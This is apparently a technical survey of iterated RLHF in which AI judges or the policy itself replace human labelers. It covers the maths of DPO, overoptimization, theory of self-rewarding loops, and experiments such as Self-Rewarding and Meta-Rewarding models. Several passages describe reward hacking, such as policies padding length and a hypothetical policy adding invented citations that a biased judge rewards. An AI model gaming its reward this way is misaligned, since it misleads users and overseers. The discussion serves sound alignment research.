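# AI Judges in Place of Human Labelers When Reward Signals Are Retrained

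## How a reward refresh loop works and who supplies the labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers first teach the model to follow instructions, then show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. A second model learns to predict those choices and gives any new answer a numerical score. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of choosing the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. There is no correct answer, but most readers will have a preference.

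Researchers call the language model being trained the policy and the model that scores its answers the reward model. A reward model is reliable, at best, on the kind of answer it was fitted to, and training changes the policy's answers. Developers therefore often run refresh rounds, in which they sample new answers from the updated policy, collect new labels and refit the reward model. Human labeling is slow and expensive, and since 2022 developers have increasingly used a language model, called the judge, to label answers instead. In some loops, the judge is the policy itself.

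### From comparisons to a trained policy

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). To turn pairs into scores, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the gap between two scores fixes how often a labeler prefers one response to the other:

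$$P(\text{labeler prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the hidden scores of the two responses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to another score.

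A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Developers fit it by minimizing, over all the pairs,

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This loss is close to zero when the model scores the winner far above the loser, and it grows with the gap when the model scores the loser higher.

Next comes policy optimization. The policy $\pi$ writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective has a second term:

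$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}\big)$$

The reference $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{ref})$ over the policy's own responses, so it rises as the policy produces responses that the reference would rarely have produced. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

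Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the separate reward model. The penalized objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{ref}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and the reward-model loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

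$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks more wrongly. The trained policy contains a reward function, the scaled log-ratio $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{ref})$, and errors in the pairs affect the policy just as they would through a reward model.

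### Why a reward fitted once goes wrong

Policy optimization moves the policy away from the responses used to fit the reward model. As a result, the reward model must score unfamiliar data, as Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Its errors on this data matter because the optimizer favors high-scoring responses, including those that score high because the reward model overrates them. Stronger optimization increases the share of overrated responses among those it finds.

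Length is the usual example. Suppose people compared answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones were often more complete. The reward model learns to associate length with quality, and the policy learns to write more. Soon the policy produces 900-word answers, and the reward model, which has no evidence at that length, scores them by extending the old trend. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists length among the most prominent biases of language-model judges too, so using a judge for scoring does not remove the problem.

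Gao, Schulman and Hilton provide the standard measurement of the effect. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes their result, optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the policy's score under a stronger, gold-standard one, even as the learned score keeps rising. A large $\beta$ delays this but leaves the policy little room to improve.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO on a fixed dataset loses its performance guarantee unless the data cover the possible responses very broadly. The DPO loss is computed only on the stored pairs, so the finished policy may put probability on responses that appear in none of them. RLHF prevents this by applying the KL penalty to the responses the policy samples.

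### One refresh round

The remedy is to fit the reward again on what the policy writes now. Wolf and colleagues set the loop out formally, and with small changes their algorithm covers most of the variants in use:

1. Sample two or more responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Have a labeler compare or score them.
3. Pool the new labels with those from earlier rounds, or keep only the new ones.
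4. Refit the reward model on the pooled labels. A loop built on DPO skips this step.
5. Optimize the policy against the new reward (or run DPO on the new pairs), starting from the last round's policy or from the original instruction-tuned one.
6. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

Responses from step 1 are on-policy data, meaning the current policy generated them rather than an older version or a different model. The loop doesn't specify who or what labels them in step 2. Wolf and colleagues used a gold labeler, a reward model of 7 billion parameters that stood in for people, and trained a policy of 410 million parameters against reward models of 70 and 160 million. Over four rounds, the retrained reward models came closer to the gold labeler and overoptimization shrank, most of all when step 3 kept every earlier label. Gains tapered off after the third round for most variants, and a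 little overoptimization remained after the fourth in all of them. This is about the most favorable case possible, since the gold labeler's labels were correct by definition.

Rounds can be much shorter than their 6,000 PPO steps. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a loop that alternates small updates to the reward model and the policy, with a simulator making the choices. Earlier algorithms of this kind collapsed after some number of batches, and a small change to the policy's update rule prevented the collapse. A refresh loop can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to who supplies the labels, so a bad result in an experiment with an AI judge may not be caused by the judge.

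### From human labelers to judges

People supplied the labels at first. Christiano and colleagues introduced RLHF in 2017, and Wolf and colleagues credit the AI company Anthropic with the first iterated version for language models. In 2022, its researchers repeatedly collected human comparisons on newer policies. AI labels at scale date from the same year, when Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a model choose between responses using written principles. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues let the policy score its own responses. Cost explains much of the shift. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent.

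A judge needs only a prompt, such as the widely copied one from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which gives the model a user's question and two answers marked A and B. The model must weigh helpfulness, accuracy, depth and similar qualities, ignore the order and length of the answers, briefly explain its comparison, and finish with a single letter: A, B, or C for a tie. Suppose the question is why the sky is blue, and answer A describes how air scatters blue light while answer B claims that the sky reflects the sea. The output might read: "Answer A gives the correct mechanism. Answer B repeats a common mistake. Verdict: A." A script then reads the letter and stores answer A as $y_w$ and answer B as $y_l$. Other prompts show one response at a time and ask for a number.

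Such a verdict can enter training in three ways. In the oldest, it replaces the human label in step 2. A reward model learns from thousands of these verdicts, and the policy trains against that reward model. The judge then runs only when new labels are due, but the reward model only approximates the judge, so it adds its own errors to the judge's.

The DPO route skips the imitation step. The judge scores several responses to each prompt, and the policy trains directly on pairs made of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. This is simple and takes little compute, but in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* the best policy trained without a reward model was only somewhat better than RLHF on fixed data and was not competitive with the version that kept one.

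The judge's score can also be the reward itself during reinforcement learning. Many such systems use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt, and add up the points for the criteria a response meets. Lambert traces the growth of this approach to late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. The judge has to score every response, and any quirk in its scoring affects the policy at every step.

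### Frozen judges, self-judges and retrained judges

Judges also differ in whether their weights change during the loop. A frozen judge is a separate model whose weights stay fixed. Its scores are comparable across rounds because it would give the same response the same score each time, apart from sampling noise. Its mistakes also stay the same, so the policy can learn to exploit them over the whole loop.

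A self-judge is the policy model itself, prompted to judge responses, so every update to the policy also changes the judge, for better or worse. The hope is that a model that learns to answer better also learns to judge better. However, the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) warns that using one model both to answer and to reward makes it harder to ensure that the rewards are accurate. Lambert adds that language models tend to rate their own responses above those of other models.

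A retrained judge is a separate model that the developers update as the loop runs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) supports the case for updating by tracing unreliable rewards to a policy that changes while its reward model stays fixed. Its method is lighter than full retraining. The reward model receives the policy's internal activations as an extra input, and a small component learns in each round how to use them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a scorer that, at every training iteration, is updated on one part of the data before it scores the rest.

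Co-evolving judges are either self-judges or retrained judges. When the average score from either kind rises from one round to the next, either the responses have improved or the judge has become more lenient, and the scores alone don't show which.

### Coverage and correctness

A refresh serves two needs that discussions of the loop often conflate. Coverage means having labels for the kind of response the policy now produces. Correctness means that those labels agree with the gold labeler or with the people whose preferences the reward is supposed to represent. Step 1 of the loop provides coverage regardless of who does the labeling, but correctness depends entirely on step 2.

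Suppose a policy has learned to end its answers with an invented citation. The original reward model was not trained on such answers, so its scores for them are extrapolations. The refresh includes pairs in which only one answer has a fake citation. A labeler who looks up the reference marks that answer down, and the next reward model penalizes fake citations. A judge that cannot look anything up may find the cited answer better supported and consistently prefer it across hundreds of pairs. The refresh then makes the problem worse, because it turns an accident of extrapolation into a learned preference for fake citations.

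The formulas above give the size of the damage. Write the judge's score as $r^* + b$, where $r^*$ is the gold labeler's score and $b$ is the judge's systematic error on that response. With unlimited fresh pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model converges on $r^* + b$, up to a constant for each prompt. Putting this into the exact solution for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r^*(x,y)/\beta\big)\, \exp\big(b(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

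If the judge overrates one of two equally good responses by an amount $\beta$, the odds that the policy writes that response rather than the other are $e \approx 2.7$ times what they would be under correct labels. More labels from the same judge do not change the bias $b$.

A majority vote cancels out many random mistakes. If nine people each pick the better response 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Asking one AI judge nine times reduces the randomness of its sampling but not its bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy with little bias, while AI preference data have little noise and more bias. This is a practitioner's summary, and people share biases too, but it fairly describes the tradeoff in using an AI judge to get plentiful labels.

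Measurements on the policy's own outputs can separate the need for coverage from the need for accurate scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports runs in which a judge's estimated probability that an answer is correct served directly as the reward. The judge scored all 25,600 responses in a run. An answer key that neither judge in the comparison had seen then showed how accurate the scores were. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy, was 0.074 for the specially calibrated judge and 0.141 for a baseline judge on the same underlying model. Both judges tended to underestimate the probability that an answer was correct, the baseline more so. The tasks had checkable answers, which made this test possible, but for open-ended writing people would have to supply the key.

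Some loops supply current responses but let the reward model label them itself. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model scores a fresh group of responses at each step, drops the ambiguous ones, splits the rest into good and bad by its own scores, and trains on that split. The reward model therefore always learns from current outputs, but if it overrates a habit of the policy, responses with that habit are labeled good and the update strengthens the mistake.

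## Theory: where a loop that grades itself ends up

A loop whose labels come from the policy itself has no outside source of correction. Its endpoint depends on the starting model and the update rule, and for a simple enough reward, the path to it can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

### The update when the reward is the model's own probability

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyze a loop in which a response's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives it:

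$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

This is a stylized self-judge that scores a response by how likely the model was to write it, without prompting the model for a verdict. Each round samples two responses per prompt from $\pi_t$, takes the gap between their log-probabilities, and fits the next policy to these gaps with a DPO-style regression. The reference in the KL penalty is $\pi_t$ itself, so it changes every round.

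Putting this reward into the exact solution from the first section, with $\beta$ as the weight on the penalty, gives

$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t \exp\big(\log \pi_t / \beta\big) = \pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Fu and colleagues put $1/\beta$ in front of the penalty in their main objective, which changes the exponent to $1+\beta$. The two versions agree at $\beta = 1$, where each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one.

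Suppose a model gives one response to a question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. Squaring the odds each round raises them to 2.25, then 5.06, then 25.6. After three rounds, the favored response has risen from 60% to about 69%, 84% and then 96%, whether or not it is correct.

Whether this helps depends on how often the model's most likely response is correct. If the 60% response is correct on 70% of many such questions, sampled answers are right 54% of the time at the start and 68% after three rounds, and they approach 70% in the limit. If it is correct on only 30%, accuracy falls from 46% to 32% over the same three rounds.

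The policy concentrates on its favored response faster when the judge changes with it. After $t$ rounds, the exponent on $\pi_0$ is $2^t$, whereas it would be $1+t$ if the reward stayed fixed at $\log \pi_0$. After three rounds, the favored response reaches 96%, compared with 84% under the fixed reward.

The reward also depends on exact wording. Suppose answer A has 60% of the probability, spread evenly over six phrasings, while answer B has 40% in a single phrasing. Squaring each phrasing's probability once and renormalizing gives A 27% and B 73%, even though A was originally more likely.

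### What the guarantee covers

Fu and colleagues track how concentrated the policy is with a quantity they call the policy condition number:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_t^*(x)$ is the policy's most likely response to the prompt. If that response always has probability one half, $\kappa_t$ is 2. Long responses make $\kappa_t$ much larger. If the most likely token has probability at most 0.9 at every step, a 100-token response has probability at most $0.9^{100}$, so $\kappa_t$ is at least 37,000.

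Their first theorem concerns one round with $n$ samples. It constructs a hard case in which any self-rewarding algorithm leaves the top response with a probability of at most one half on a share of prompts of order at least $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi| / n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models. One half matters because greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, always finds the most likely full response if it has more than half the probability, but can miss it otherwise. For example, if 60% of responses begin with "The" and split evenly between two endings, while the other 40% are a single response beginning with "A", greedy decoding starts with "The" and misses the most likely response. In this artificial hard case, most prompts reveal nothing about the model, so ordinary prompts may be much easier.

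The main theorem covers $T$ rounds. Up to constants and logarithms,

$$\mathbb{P}_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x) \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\,\right]$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final policy does not put nearly all its probability on its top response. The right side falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the part that depends on the initial model, through $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues take this to explain why self-rewarding works: early rounds make the model stable and reduce the effect of a poor initial model, and later progress depends on sample size.

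The theorem rests on three main assumptions. Realizability requires the exact solution of the penalized objective to lie within the class of models that training can produce. Minimum confidence requires the top response to have probability at least $c > 0$, and positive margin requires it to beat the runner-up by at least $\gamma > 0$ in log-probability, both on every prompt in every round. Because $\gamma$ is the smallest gap over all prompts, two near-identical phrasings can make it tiny even if, as Fu and colleagues argue, exact ties almost never occur.

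The exponential fading also helps less than it appears to, because extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The minimum that defines $c$ includes round 0, so every initial top response has probability at least $c$, and $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The second term in the brackets therefore starts no larger than the first. For example, with $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.01$, $\kappa_0 = 100$, $\delta = 0.5$ and the 60-to-40 margin, $\gamma = 0.405$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 0.99 after one round, 0.64 after two and 0.54 after three, and it never drops below 0.49. A poor initial model still raises this floor, because it lowers $c$.

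The theorem also requires $\beta$, which multiplies the penalty in the proof, to be no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 samples and a constant of 1, that limit is 0.01, which makes the exponent in the update 101. One exact round then turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into more than $10^{17}$ to 1. The theorem therefore covers updates that settle on the current favorite almost immediately, and does not apply to the gradual three-round climb in the example above.

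Every quantity in the result comes from the policy, and none comes from human preferences or a gold labeler. The response $y_T^*$ is the final model's most probable response. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". They prove internal consistency, meaning that the model becomes confident in its answers. CREAM, a self-rewarding method with a regularizer that keeps rewards similar between rounds, targets a related kind of consistency. The theorem does not cover a self-judge that reads a response and writes a score, as in the work of Yuan and colleagues, because such scores need not follow the model's probabilities. Fu and colleagues list extending the result to full Transformer networks, the architecture of today's language models, as an open problem.

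### When sharpening helps

Huang, Block and colleagues developed the single-round version of this theory earlier, in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), and call the process sharpening. A loop without outside feedback cannot create information, so they look for gains from knowledge that is already in the model but seldom appears in its responses. A model can often check a response more easily than it can produce one. For example, computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is intractable in the worst case.

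Their measure of difficulty, the coverage coefficient, is the same quantity as $\kappa_0$. They prove that, in the worst case, reaching an error rate of $\epsilon$ requires a number of sampled responses that grows roughly as $\kappa_0 \log|\Pi| / \epsilon^2$. Fine-tuning on the best of many samples matches this growth rate. A variant that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid the dependence on $\kappa_0$, but only when the model class has helpful structure.

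The theory leaves open whether probable responses are good ones, so Huang and colleagues tested it on reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They sampled 50 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest log-probability. This beat ordinary sampling for every pairing of model and task. The results against greedy decoding were mixed, although on every task at least one model improved. When they fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the selected responses, its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose by about 19% relative to greedy decoding. The gain was about 2% on the easier GSM8k problems. Both figures come from the best checkpoint during training, which inflates them somewhat.

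Sharpening failed in two ways. With a weak base model such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a response's probability predicted its correctness poorly, and choosing the most probable of more samples could lower accuracy. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on GSM8k, the highest-probability responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning. Every added token lowers a response's probability, so this reward favors short responses, whereas prompted judges tend to favor long ones. Two other self-rewards, probability per token and the most common final answer, generally gave larger gains. Counting final answers also solves the problem of the six phrasings, because it pools their probability.

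The same limit applies to repeated rounds. Raising probabilities to a positive power never changes their order, so exact updates can only concentrate probability on the base model's most probable response, however many rounds they run. Real training uses finite samples and can change the order, but the theory gives no reason to expect the new order to be better. These experiments also don't show that more probable responses are better in open-ended writing, where many refresh loops are used.

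### Guarantees that need a true labeler

The theory of iterative RLHF reaches a stronger conclusion, but it also assumes more. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the algorithm can query a preference oracle $P^*$. For any two responses to a prompt, $P^*$ gives the true probability that the first is better, and each query returns a random verdict that favors the first response with that probability. The oracle need not follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it can represent circular preferences in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

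Each round fits a preference model to all the verdicts collected so far and computes the policy that does best under it. The algorithm then picks a second policy whose comparisons with the first are the most uncertain, samples pairs of responses from the two, and queries $P^*$ on each pair. After enough rounds, it has produced at least one policy that no rival beats by more than $\epsilon$ once the KL penalties are included. The number of rounds depends on the complexity of the class of preference models, which must contain $P^*$, and the number of verdicts per round grows as $1/\epsilon^2$.

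Ye and colleagues cite earlier RLHF measurements to show how far training moves a policy from its original data. In those measurements, the trained policy's probability for a response averaged more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times the initial model's. Ye and colleagues tested a practical version of the algorithm by running three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model, with a preference model built on Llama-3-8B as the oracle. The oracle preferred the resulting model over one trained with the same method on fixed data in 78% of comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge, the model had a win rate of 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for the one trained on fixed data. As in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the labeler used in training was correct by definition.

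The proof still holds if an AI judge replaces $P^*$, provided that the judge's preferences stay fixed and lie in the model class. The guarantee then applies to the judge's preferences. Suppose the judge's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most $b$ on every pair. Replacing the judge with the true oracle then changes any policy's average result against a rival by at most $b$. The best policy scores exactly one half against itself under either labeler, so a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best for the judge is within $\epsilon + b$ of the best for people. More labels reduce $\epsilon$ but not $b$. This argument fails with a co-evolving judge, since the oracle changes between rounds.

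### Random and systematic label errors

Ye and colleagues' oracle returns noisy verdicts, but their proof still holds because the noise averages out. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 60% of the time, and a careless labeler enters the wrong verdict on a random 20% of pairs. A still wins $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 56\%$ of the recorded comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons the standard error is half a percentage point, so the data clearly show that A is better. But the random mistakes make the gap between A and B look smaller than it is, so the policy moves less in each round.

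Now suppose A and B are equally good, but a judge scores A too high by 0.5 because A ends with a summary. The judge picks A with probability $\sigma(0.5)$, about 62%. Write $p$ for the true preference rate, $p_J$ for the judge's and $\hat p$ for the estimate from $N$ labels. The mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big] = (p_J - p)^2 + \frac{p_J(1-p_J)}{N}$$

Only the second term depends on $N$. With 100 labels the typical error is about 13 percentage points, and with 10,000 labels it is still about 12.

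The difference between random and constant errors widens over rounds. If fresh random errors push the log-odds of some feature up or down by 0.5 each round, the pushes partly cancel, and the typical displacement grows with the square root of the number of rounds, reaching 1 after four rounds and 2 after sixteen. A constant push of 0.5 in one direction adds up to 2 after four rounds and 8 after sixteen.

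### A toy model of a slightly biased judge

The following toy model does not come from any published paper. A policy ends 10% of its responses with a summary. Readers do not care either way, but a frozen judge slightly prefers the summary, and its bias divided by the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.5. By the exact solution in the first section, each round of optimization multiplies the odds of a summary by $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$. The table compares four versions of the loop.

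| Round | Each round continues from the last policy | Each round restarts from the initial policy | Half the training data stays fixed | Unbiased labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 15.5% | 12.7% | 10% |
| 2 | 23% | 15.5% | 14.7% | 10% |
| 3 | 33% | 15.5% | 16.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 45% | 15.5% | 17.0% | 10% |

In the first version, the penalty applies relative to the previous round's policy, so the factors multiply. The odds that a response ends with a summary start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ over four rounds. After eight rounds, 86% of responses end with a summary. Restarting from the initial policy each round applies the factor only once. Ye and colleagues ran their experiment this way, refitting a preference model to all the data each time. In the version with fixed data, half of each round's training examples come from the initial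 policy, and prevalence levels off at about 19%. The unbiased column assumes enough labels for random error to be negligible.

Restarting also stops real improvements from compounding, because the same calculation applies to a useful feature that the judge rightly prefers by the same amount. The model is also very simplified. It assumes perfect optimization and a bias of constant size, and it doesn't account for readers who might start to mind when nearly half the answers end with a summary.

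### What carries over from self-consuming loops

The pattern in the first column also appears in research on self-consuming loops, in which generative models train on their own earlier outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies image generators whose users pick a favorite from $K$ candidates, with the next model trained only on the picks. In the limit of large $K$, each round multiplies the probability of an image by $e^r$, up to a normalizing constant, where $r$ is the reward that governs the users' choices. After $t$ rounds the result is the same as one run of RLHF from the initial model with $\beta = 1/t$, so four rounds are equivalent to one run with a quarter of the one-round penalty.

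This also applies to a frozen judge, because the proof requires only a fixed reward function, whether or not people hold it. The process is slower when the judge chooses among fewer responses. If the summary-loving judge picks one response from each pair and the policy trains on the winners, prevalence after four rounds is about 22% instead of 45%. The endpoint is the same for any $K$ of at least 2. Ferbach and colleagues prove that training only on the picked responses converges to those with the highest reward among the responses the initial model could produce, and that variation in reward disappears. Reward here includes the judge's bias. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, selecting images by a classifier's confidence amplified the classifier's biases.

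The closest analogue to a co-evolving judge is a theoretical model of users whose preferences change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users' preferences drift toward the average features of what a generative model produces. When the generative model trains only on the outputs its users pick, any single output can become an endpoint, where the model produces nothing else and users have come to prefer it. The paper proves that an output locks in under strict conditions, when it already makes up more than three quarters of what the model produces and users' preferences already lie close to it. A self-judge's preferences also change with the policy's outputs, but the drift rule is an assumption about people, and a language model's judgments could move differently.

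In both lines of work, mixing in a fixed set of reference data stabilizes the loop. Ferbach and colleagues show that the policy then stays within a bounded distance of the reference while the reward still rises above its initial level. Wei and colleagues show that the loop reaches the same endpoint from any starting point if the share of synthetic data is small enough. Their proof seems to require a very small share, because its sensitivity constant is about 139 when users' choices are moderately sharp, which would limit synthetic data to less than 1% of the mix. That constant is loose, so real loops may well be stable at much higher shares.

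A stable loop can still settle in the wrong place, as the 19% in the toy model shows. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes experiments that altered 20% of the preference pairs in a CIFAR-10 loop, either at random or with a targeted attack that chose which pairs to corrupt. Adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model from the targeted attack. An AI judge's errors are not chosen to do damage, but like the attack they push in a consistent direction, and a small share of human-written data would only partly offset them.

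## Experiments in which the model judges its own outputs

The toy model above predicts steady drift under a judge with a fixed bias, and when a model judges itself, the judge can also change from round to round. Yet in the experiment that started this line of work, Yuan and colleagues reported that one model got better at both answering and judging over a few rounds. Later experiments used smaller models, more rounds or stricter scoring, and in most of them the gains from plain self-judging leveled off or reversed.

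### The original self-rewarding loop

Before the loop began, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked answers. They used 3,200 top-ranked answers to train the model to follow instructions and 1,630 worked evaluations to train it to judge. To produce the evaluations, they had an early version of the model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept only the evaluations whose scores matched the human ranking.

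The judging prompt tells the model to award up to five points, one each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering the basics usefully, being clear and well organized in an assistant's voice, and showing expert quality without padding. The model writes a short justification, then the total. With this additive prompt, the model's rankings matched people's on 65.1% of pairs, compared with 26.6% for the same model when the prompt presented the five-point scale as a choice between quality levels.

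In each round, a fixed model (Llama 2-Chat 70B) generated new prompts. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt and scored each response three times, and the scores were averaged. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair for DPO unless they tied. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Yuan and colleagues count the supervised training on human data as the first of three iterations, so the policy trained on its own scores only twice.

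On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The policy won 9.94% of comparisons after supervised training, 15.38% after one round of training on its own judgments, and 20.44% after two. In direct comparisons on another 256 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the first-round version 55.5% of the time and the supervised version 11.7% of the time, and the rest were ties. The second-round version beat the first-round version 47.7% to 12.5%.

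Gains were weakest on questions with right and wrong answers. Win rates on AlpacaEval's math and logic prompts did not improve, and accuracy on the GSM8k math problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, which fits the sharpening result from the previous section. They also note that the training data was built from Open Assistant prompts, which put little emphasis on reasoning.

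The average response on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gains, but they did not correct for it.

The loop also depended on its human-ranked evaluations. When the researchers left them out, the model often ignored the scoring format, and the scores it did give mostly converged on 4. This left 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, and the resulting models performed much worse. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the model on 11,254 responses it had scored 5 out of 5, without any rejected responses, and saw no improvement.

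### What the judge's accuracy was measured on

The claim that the judge improved is based on its agreement with human rankings. After instruction training alone, the model ordered 65.1% of answer pairs the way people had. Training on the 1,630 evaluations raised this to 78.7%, and the two self-judged rounds raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from human rankings, before the self-judged rounds began.

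The later gains are also small in absolute terms. The test set had 541 examples and an average of 2.85 ranked answers per prompt. If each example is one answer, the set has about 190 prompts and somewhat more than 500 pairs, so a three-point gain corresponds to 15 or 20 pairs. Other measures moved less evenly. The share of perfect-scoring answers that people had also ranked first rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2%.

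More importantly, the test set stayed the same and contained human-written answers from Open Assistant. In the loop, the judge scored the policy's own responses, which more than doubled in length over the two rounds. A judge can become less accurate on long machine-written answers while staying accurate on short human ones. This test would not detect that change because, in the terms of the first section, it checks correctness without coverage.

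### Meta-Rewarding: judging the judgments

Yuan and colleagues' loop trains the model to judge only at the start, so any later improvement in judging is a by-product of learning to answer. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* that this is why such loops saturate quickly. If the judge doesn't improve, the policy soon has little left to learn from it or starts to exploit its errors. They therefore had the model judge its own judgments and trained it on the results.

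They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and first fine-tuned it on evaluation examples from the earlier experiment. They then ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. A full round has six steps:

1. The policy writes seven responses to each prompt.
2. The same model scores every response 11 times with the five-point prompt, and the average is the response's score.
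3. A length rule, described below, picks a preferred and a rejected response.
4. For each prompt, the model takes the response whose 11 scores varied most and compares the judgments of it two at a time, deciding which one applied the scoring rules more accurately. In this role, Wu and colleagues call it the meta-judge.
5. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the wins into a rating for each judgment, and the highest- and lowest-rated judgments form a second kind of preference pair.
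6. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair.

The scoring step alone produces about 385,000 judgments per round. The meta-judge compares each pair of judgments in both orders, and wins from the favored position count for less. If judgments shown first win 70% of the time, a win from first position counts 0.3 and a win from second counts 0.7.

The length rule treats responses with similar scores as equally good. Its tolerance is a fraction of the gap between the best and worst scores. Suppose the best of seven responses scores 4.8, the worst scores 3.8, and the tolerance is 0.4. The rule picks the shortest response scoring 4.4 or higher as the winner and the longest response scoring 4.2 or lower as the loser. With a tolerance of zero, it picks the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, as the original method did. In the self-rewarding baseline's fourth round, a tolerance of zero made responses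 longer and lowered the length-controlled win rate, a version of the AlpacaEval score that adjusts for response length.

Wu and colleagues gave the baseline the same length rule, so the comparison isolates the effect of the added judge training. The table shows length-controlled win rates in percent.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
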